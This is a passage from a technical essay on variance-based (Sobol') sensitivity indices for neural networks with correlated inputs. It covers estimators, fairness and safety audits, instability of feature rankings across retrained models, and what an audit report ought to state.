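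The results of Hahn and colleagues show the same warning sign. The average value was 0.999, close to the expected 1, for the first convolution in LeNet-5, which is linear, but 0.79 and 0.89 for two fully connected layers deeper in the network. Sampling error may contribute, but dependence between the components is a likely cause. They acknowledge that the components are not strictly independent and use the method mainly to compare networks and monitor training. Even these comparisons could partly reflect how different networks respond to the remaining dependence.

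Sobol' indices computed for principal components don't carry over to pixels, even if the components are exactly independent. For example, suppose the function is X_1X_2 and the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The principal components are proportional to X_1 + X_2 and X_1 − X_2, and they are independent. The function equals ((X_1 + X_2)² − (X_1 − X_2)²)/4, so its mean dimension in the components is 1. Its mean dimension in the original inputs is 2 when they are sampled independently from their marginal distributions. In photographs, a principal component usually covers much of the frame, so an interaction between two components doesn't identify two regions that interact.

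### Networks trained on strongly correlated grids

Correlation also affects which function a network learns. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, using simulated maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. The true output was a sum of one nonlinear function per cell, so the correct contribution of every cell was known. They trained ten networks for each combination of four training-set sizes and nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations, 360 networks in all.

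The study compared the true contributions with those from SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for single predictions, and from the gradient multiplied by the input. It did not calculate Sobol' indices. Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement, but it made agreement vary much more when training sets were smaller. With a million training samples, agreement was high at every level of correlation.

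Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions that predict about equally well. Their main evidence is that two measures of how faithfully an explanation describes its network did not fall as correlation increased. The networks X_1 and 10X_1 − 9X_2 are an extreme case of the same problem. A Sobol' index that reflects how a network uses each input should also differ between such networks, even when calculated exactly.

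Agreement with the truth rose sharply when Krell and colleagues replaced single cells with 2 × 2 blocks, because networks often differed only in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Explaining whole blocks gave nearly the same results as adding up the SHAP values of their cells. The researchers take this as a sign that correlation did not distort SHAP, but the two approaches must agree for any additive function with a fixed baseline, and the true function here was additive. In an earlier study of a network that predicts coastal fog, the choice of grouping could reverse the explanation.

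When the truth is unknown, training several networks and comparing their explanations is a useful check. In these simulations, explanations that agreed across networks were closer to the truth. The networks were fully connected, so the result may not hold for convolutional ones.

### First-order indices for 174,128 inputs

Some estimators need no extra model runs for additional inputs. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) sort an existing sample into bins by the value of X_i, compute the variance of the output in each bin, and average these variances. Dividing this average by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives S_i. They use the same sample for every input, and the program reads it in batches because the whole sample would not fit in memory.

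The inputs in this work are a network's weights rather than pixels. Analog chips store weights as electrical conductances with random programming errors, so engineers want to know which weights need the most precision. The researchers simulated 50,000 versions of a satellite-image network with 10,696 weights and 750,000 versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 174,128 weights.

They estimated only first-order indices. Pick-freeze would require setting each conductance to a chosen value, which neither the hardware nor its simulator allows. Estimating total-order indices from existing samples takes far more data.

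Noise is a problem even for first-order indices. In a test with 1,000 inputs, the true indices summed to 0.35, but the positive estimates summed to 4.37 with 1,000 samples and 0.36 with 100,000. Portone and colleagues therefore discard estimates they cannot distinguish from zero. They infer the size of the noise from the negative estimates, since a true first-order index is never negative.

This left 209 weights in the satellite network, with indices that sum to 0.96, and 1,205 in the CIFAR-10 network, with indices that sum to 0.28. The authors suggest that interactions explain much of the remaining variance in the CIFAR-10 network, which is plausible but not established. If the programming errors are independent, the 172,923 discarded weights could account for all of this variance with an average index of only 0.000004, less than a tenth of the cut-off.

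The binned estimator would also work on correlated pixels, because it uses only the values of X_i and the output. The noise filter might not, because it relies on most of the true indices being close to zero, and every pixel that is correlated with an influential one has a positive first-order index. A sum above 1 would also no longer be a sign of noise, since the exact sum for the ten correlated sensors described earlier is 9.1.

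### Concepts in place of pixels

Another option is to describe the image with a few meaningful quantities before the decomposition. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* starts with a list of concepts, which are phrases such as "markings and lanes for traffic". A vision-language model scores how well each concept matches the image. Boosted trees then predict the class from these scores, and TreeHFD splits the trees' output into one curve per concept. The final model keeps only the concepts whose curves have the largest variance, often about five per class.

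The scores remain dependent, which the decomposition allows, but its density condition is doubtful for two phrases that mean nearly the same thing.

The paper compared its model with a sparse linear one, using about five concepts per class. It also added irrelevant concepts, whose scores were partly copied from those of relevant ones, to see how many each model selected.

| Data set | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, Hoeffding | Irrelevant share of selected concepts, linear | Irrelevant share of selected concepts, Hoeffding |
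|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (10 classes) | 0.830 | 0.864 | 50% | 0% |
| CUB birds (200 classes) | 0.441 | 0.404 | 72% | 24% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.412 | 0.605 | 72% | 3.8% |

These experiments use only single-concept curves, so they don't estimate interactions. If concepts interact, the authors suggest adding a new concept to represent the combination. That may help prediction, but it turns the interaction into a first-order effect of the new concept.

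For most of the data sets, the result is a new classifier, not an explanation of an existing one. One experiment did imitate a trained object detector, using 73 concepts for vehicles, aircraft and boats. With about ten concepts per class, the imitation reproduced 73% to 80% of the variance in the detector's scores. The remaining 20% to 27% could include interactions or visual details that none of the concepts describe.

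### Which orders can be estimated

For independent inputs such as masks, computing power is not the main limit on estimating pairs. Suppose an analyst adds a second set of hybrids, each copying sample B except for one column taken from sample A. If a hybrid from the first set has column i swapped and one from the second set has column j swapped, the two agree on exactly inputs i and j. Comparing their outputs gives the closed index of that pair. Estimating all 7,260 pairs of an 11 × 11 grid then takes only 32 × (2 × 121 + 2) = 7,808 runs.

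With 32 random rows and a roughly normal output, the estimate of each closed index is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.25. The interaction indices of all pairs sum to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 0.00014. Reducing the error to that size would take about 100 million rows. Finding a single strong pair with an index of 0.1 is more realistic. An error of 0.02 takes about 5,000 rows, which means 1.2 million runs for one image, or 170,000 on a 4 × 4 grid. Quasi-random masks may reduce these numbers. The larger grid has 287,980 triples, so searching all of them is practical only for very strong interactions.

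For inputs with thousands of dimensions, an analyst can estimate first-order indices if the sample is large enough. Total-order indices and their sum are feasible if the analyst can run the network on independent inputs. They measure the combined strength of interactions without identifying individual ones. Estimating every interaction is realistic only for a handful of inputs, such as the three image changes Bahr and colleagues studied.

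Less can be estimated when the inputs are real pixels drawn from their joint distribution. The single-sample estimators can estimate first-order indices and the closed indices of pairs, but subtracting the first-order indices from a pair's closed index does not isolate interaction when the pixels are correlated. A single pixel's total-order index is usually close to zero because its neighbours almost determine its value. Estimating the total-order index of a whole region requires realistic replacements for that region given the rest of the image, so the result depends on the model that generates them.

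## What the indices can support in a safety audit

An audit usually starts from a claim about a network, for example that a credit model does not use an applicant's sex or that a controller can work without one of its sensors. When inputs are correlated, an index that supports one such claim may be irrelevant to another.

### "The network does not use this input"

The shuffled total index is the best one for testing the claim that the network does not use input i. A clearly positive value of either this index or T_i disproves the claim. A T_i near zero doesn't support it, because the input may have a near-duplicate. When inputs are correlated, S_i is not evidence for or against the claim.

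A shuffled index of zero supports the claim only if the sample contains the cases in which the network would respond to the input. Suppose a network uses X_2 only when X_3 takes a value that occurs once in 10,000 cases. A sample of 1,000 rows contains no such case 90% of the time, and the estimated index is then exactly zero. If swapping X_2 changes the output in none of N independent rows, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/N of such swaps would change it, which is 0.3% for 1,000 rows. This limit applies only to how often the network responds to X_2, and the response could still be large when it occurs.

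### "This input can be removed"

T_i is the right index for removing input i if the auditor may replace the network with the best possible predictor that doesn't use that input. Likewise, the total index of a group is right for removing several inputs together. If the auditor keeps the original network, they have to measure the error caused by whatever is substituted for the removed inputs.

All of these assume that the inputs will stay as correlated as they were in the audit data. For Y = X_1 + X_2 with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9, replacing X_1 with 0.9X_2 causes an error of 5% of the output variance. If the two inputs become independent, the same substitution causes an error of 1.81/2, or about 90%. A redundant sensor is most valuable when the other sensors stop agreeing with it, and T_i gives almost no weight to that situation if it is rare in the data.

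### "This input carries information about a protected trait"

This claim concerns the data, so no index of the network's output can establish it. The auditor has to replace the output with the trait A and calculate Var(E[A|X_i]) / Var(A). For a yes-or-no trait, this index is zero only if the input and the trait are independent.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss information that they carry together. Suppose a trait is present exactly when two independent yes-or-no inputs differ, and each answer is equally likely. Each input alone has a closed index of zero, but the pair has a closed index of one because the two inputs together determine the trait.

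The first-order index of a protected trait A, S_A = Var(E[Y|A]) / Var(Y), measures how much the network's output varies with the trait, even if the network never receives A. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* describes a "bouncing" contribution, in which a variable affects the output only through another input. Such a variable has a positive first-order index but a total-order index of zero. An auditor who finds this pattern for a protected trait has evidence that the output varies with the trait through other inputs.

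S_A can be small even when the disparity is large. Suppose a network approves 20% of applicants in one group and 50% of everyone else. If the group makes up half of all applicants, S_A is 0.10. If it makes up 2%, S_A is only 0.007, although the gap in approval rates is the same. An auditor should therefore report the approval rates next to the index.

S_A also misses differences that leave the average unchanged. Suppose two groups have normally distributed risk scores with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. Then S_A is zero, but a lender that rejects everyone with a score above 2 rejects 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* recommends Cramér–von Mises indices for such cases. A Cramér–von Mises index is a weighted average, over all thresholds t, of the Sobol' index of the event that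 the output is at most t. Thresholds where this event has a larger variance get more weight.

### "These two inputs act jointly"

S_12 under the product distribution measures interaction in the function itself, but using it assumes that the network's behaviour on unrealistic input combinations matters. The share of variance that no sum of single-input functions can reproduce measures interaction on the data. S_12 under the joint distribution does not support a claim of either kind of interaction.

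*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* instead uses the four indices of Mara and Tarantola. It treats a large gap between the first-order and total index of the same pair as a sign that an input matters mainly through joint contributions. This rule works for correlated normal inputs but can fail for other kinds of dependence. Suppose X_1 is standard normal, X_2 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |X_1|, and the network returns X_2. The full first-order and total indices of X_1 are 0 and 0.36, and the independent first-order and total indices of X_2 are 0.64 and 1. Although the network uses only X_2, both gaps are 0.36 because X_1 determines how widely X_2 varies.

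An auditor who can run the network has a simpler test. With all other inputs fixed, choose two values for each input and calculate

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

An auditor can test whether two inputs interact by changing each one separately and then both together, from the same starting point and with all other inputs fixed. If the network adds a function of one input to a function of the other, the joint change shifts the output by the sum of the two separate shifts. A single discrepancy larger than rounding error proves that the two inputs interact, whatever their correlation. It doesn't show how much the interaction matters in use.

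### How auditors use the indices

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, includes Sobol' indices in its collection of assurance techniques. It suggests using them to find which atmospheric measurements must be most precise for a climate model and which economic indicators drive a financial risk model. In its fairness example, an auditor measures how much of the variance in a credit model's predictions comes from zip code, a possible proxy for race.

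According to the entry, the method takes thousands of model runs, assumes independent inputs, becomes harder to use beyond 10 to 20 inputs, and requires input distributions that may not match reality. The independence assumption is a problem for the entry's own fairness example, because zip code can be a proxy for race only if the two are dependent, and zip code is likely to be related to income as well. A model that uses only income could therefore give zip code a large first-order index. A shuffled index would show that the model uses zip code, but not that zip code is a proxy for race.

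Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used Sobol' indices to check for side effects of another audit method. They tested whether language models treat people differently by gender or race. To do this, they changed the models' internal activations along a direction that represents the trait, known as a steering vector, instead of editing the text. In one task, the models rated the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants, each described by 20 variables. They measured bias by how quickly the predicted risk changed with the strength of the steering, not by a Sobol' index.

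To check whether steering also disturbed the model's representation of an applicant's finances, the researchers calculated first-order indices for variables such as credit history and employment duration, with and without the change in gender. Among the five most important variables for each of four models, steering changed no index by more than 0.01. Stating the gender in the text changed the indices by up to 0.02, and adding a first name changed them by up to 0.07.

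Cyberey and colleagues point out that the indices assume independent inputs, and that a few of the variables, such as age and housing, had weak to moderate correlations. For three of the four models, the five baseline indices alone also sum to between 1.05 and 1.15, but the first-order indices of independent inputs can't exceed 1 in total. Dependence or estimation error could explain this, so the values aren't reliable shares of variance.

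The comparison before and after steering depends less on that reading, because the applicants' data stayed the same. But equal indices don't prove that the model still uses the variables in the same way. Doubling the output or adding a constant to it leaves every Sobol' index unchanged. Reversing the effect of one variable in an additive model also leaves them unchanged if the inputs are independent. The check can detect a shift in relative importance, but a full test for side effects would also have to compare the predictions.

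### Rankings from retrained networks

Two networks that fit the same data equally well can use correlated inputs differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about ranking features by importance. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance score in that model.
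- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The theorem's one premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which j scores higher and another in which k does. Under this premise, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a complete ranking places j above k, stability requires the same order for every model, including the one in which k scores higher, and the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

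The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its premise, so the main question is when the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it always holds if the features play symmetric roles in the data and a randomised training procedure treats them alike. Each order then occurs in half of the trained models, provided that exact ties never happen. They acknowledge that their argument against ties is informal.

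The fairness-audit theorem covers a feature that is a proxy for a protected trait and a correlated feature that is not. If the two have similar true importance, an audit of one trained model is about equally likely to rank either one higher. Two auditors who each train their own model would disagree half the time about whether the proxy ranks higher. In the lending example, the features are income and debt-to-income ratio, so the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant could depend on the random seed used in training.

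The theorem's condition for "similar" is too loose to guarantee that the two orders are equally likely. For a single model, it allows the average scores to differ by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the score difference across models. By the researchers' formula, the less common order appears in 50% of models only if the average scores are equal. It appears in 16% if they differ by one standard deviation and in about 2% if they differ by two.

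Feature rankings can differ considerably between networks trained for the same task. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on breast-cancer data with 30 features and ranked the features by SHAP values. For 87% of the 435 feature pairs, the less common order appeared in more than a tenth of the networks. When the SHAP values of one fixed network were recalculated with different reference samples, only 11% of pairs were this unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between networks. The test data also changed between runs, which adds some variation. For boosted trees, keeping the test data fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

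The theorem applies to any non-negative importance score, not only SHAP. In tests with boosted trees, 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. The figure was 92% for an approximate version of SAGE, which uses Shapley's rule to divide a model's predictive power among its inputs.

Some versions of the Sobol' indices can rank inputs differently for networks with almost the same error. Shuffled total indices and product-distribution indices depend on a network's behavior away from the data, where retrained networks can differ widely. If X_1 and X_2 are nearly equal, one network may return X_1 and another X_2 with almost the same error. The shuffled total indices of X_1 and X_2 are then about 1 and 0 for the first network, and about 0 and 1 for the second.

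S_i and T_i under the joint distribution are more stable because they depend only on the outputs for realistic inputs. If the outputs of two networks are scaled to variance 1 and their difference has standard deviation δ, neither √S_i nor √T_i can differ by more than δ between the networks, because each is the length of a projection of the scaled output. For example, if δ is 0.05, two inputs with first-order indices of 0.49 and 0.25 can't reverse their ranking, since the square roots are 0.2 apart and that gap can shrink by at most 0.1. Near-duplicate inputs often have almost equal indices, so their ranking can still reverse, and the theorem then applies to them.

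A deployed network with fixed weights has one set of scores, and Caraker and colleagues agree that its ranking is still reproducible. The theorem limits what an auditor can conclude from that network about others trained in the same way, including its next version.

The researchers propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. For the two most unstable features in the breast-cancer data, averages over 25 boosted-tree models still disagreed 30% of the time. The disagreement disappeared with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50 in total. The average also describes many retrained networks rather than the deployed one. If the deployed network relies on one of two similar sensors, the average may show a tie and hide which sensor's failure would be dangerous.

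### Output variance is not harm

A Sobol' index measures how much an input contributes to the output's variance, which may have little to do with safety. For example, let Y = X_1 + 10Z, where X_1 is standard normal and Z is an independent fault signal that equals 1 in one case out of 10,000 and 0 otherwise. Any output above 8 is a failure. The fault signal causes almost every failure, but its first-order index is only about 0.01.

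Reliability engineers therefore replace Y with a failure indicator, which is 1 if the output crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the failure probability is p, the indicator has variance p(1 − p), and the analyst divides this variance among the inputs. This method is called target sensitivity analysis. The first-order index of Z rises from 0.01 to 0.98 in the example. In conditional sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead studies how the output varies among the failures.

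Using a failure indicator as the output doesn't remove the problems that dependent inputs cause. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs by importance sampling* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) therefore uses Shapley effects of the indicator. These effects can still be positive for an input that the model doesn't use.

Rare failures also take many runs to sample. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million random runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing inputs from a different distribution in which failures are common. It then weights each result by the input's true probability density divided by its density under the new distribution. Demange-Chryst and colleagues estimate the Shapley effects without further model runs by reusing the sample that estimated the failure probability.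 Their method needs a new distribution that suits the problem, and it works only for a small number of inputs because it relies on nearest neighbours.

Monteiro and colleagues developed a version for more than ten inputs that avoids neighbours. They rewrite the closed index of a set u for the failure indicator as

closed index of u = p/(1 − p) × (average of R_u over failures − 1)

where R_u is the probability density of the observed values of u among failures, divided by their density among all cases. In the example, a fault signal of 1 is about 10,000 times as common among failures as overall. Multiplying this by the failure probability of 0.000098 gives the index of 0.98. The method needs only a sample of failures, an estimate of p and a known input distribution. The difficult step is estimating the density among failures for large sets of inputs.

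A test with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about one in 1,000 used 5,000 failures and 100 random orders of the inputs. A mixture of five normal distributions gave the most precise density estimates overall. Normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a distribution, took 26 hours, compared with about an hour and a half, and had difficulty estimating the largest Shapley effects.

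A harder test used a model of wildfire spread with ten inputs, including wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel, which had a correlation of −0.8. Failure meant the fire spread faster than 60 centimetres per second, which happened in about one case in 10,000. From 5,400 failures, three density estimators gave similar Shapley effects, but none reached the reference values. Agreement between methods therefore didn't guarantee accuracy. The error bounds in this work don't solve this problem, because they describe how far an estimate may lie from the estimator's average, which can itself be wrong.

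A failure indicator also ignores severity, since an output just above the threshold counts the same as a catastrophic one. Every variance-based index averages over a distribution of inputs, so an attacker who chooses an input that almost never occurs can cause a failure that has practically no effect on any of the indices.

### What an audit report should state

To interpret an index, a reader needs to know which inputs the auditor considered possible. The auditor should therefore report the data used, the period they cover, the version of the network, and whether the index refers to the joint or the product distribution. The auditor should also define the output, because the ranking of the inputs for a score can be the opposite of their ranking for a failure indicator.

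How the auditor drew replacement values is the essential detail about the estimator. Shuffling a column and drawing from a conditional distribution estimate different quantities, even if the software labels both as total-order indices. The audit report should also state the number of rows and model runs, and any model used for the conditional draws.

A list of pairwise correlations can miss strong dependence among the inputs. For example, an input that is the sum of nine independent inputs with equal variances has a correlation of only 0.33 with each of them, even though together they determine it exactly. A better summary is how accurately each input can be predicted from the others with a method that can detect nonlinear relationships.

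If the auditor grouped correlated inputs, the report should say how, and whether the auditor did so before or after seeing the results. It should also give the closed and total indices of each group. Caraker and colleagues recommend disclosing how often the order of inputs within a group changes between retrained models and describing those inputs as interchangeable. That description may fit the training procedure, but a particular deployed network may use only one input from the group.

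An audit should state which uncertainty its error bars cover. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* proves that estimates of all four Mara–Tarantola indices are approximately normal for large sample sizes n, with errors that shrink as 1/√n, so an auditor can calculate confidence intervals. These intervals cover sampling error for one fixed network. The auditor needs a separate interval for variation between retrained networks, and needs to check for bias from an approximate conditional distribution by testing the method on a function with known indices and similar dependence between inputs.

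A finding that meets these requirements might read: "On 20,000 loan applications from 2025, income and debt ratio together predict 41% of the variance in this network's risk score (95% confidence interval for sampling error: 38% to 44%). This is a closed index under the joint distribution, estimated from the existing sample. The two inputs have a correlation of −0.85, so we do not rank them."
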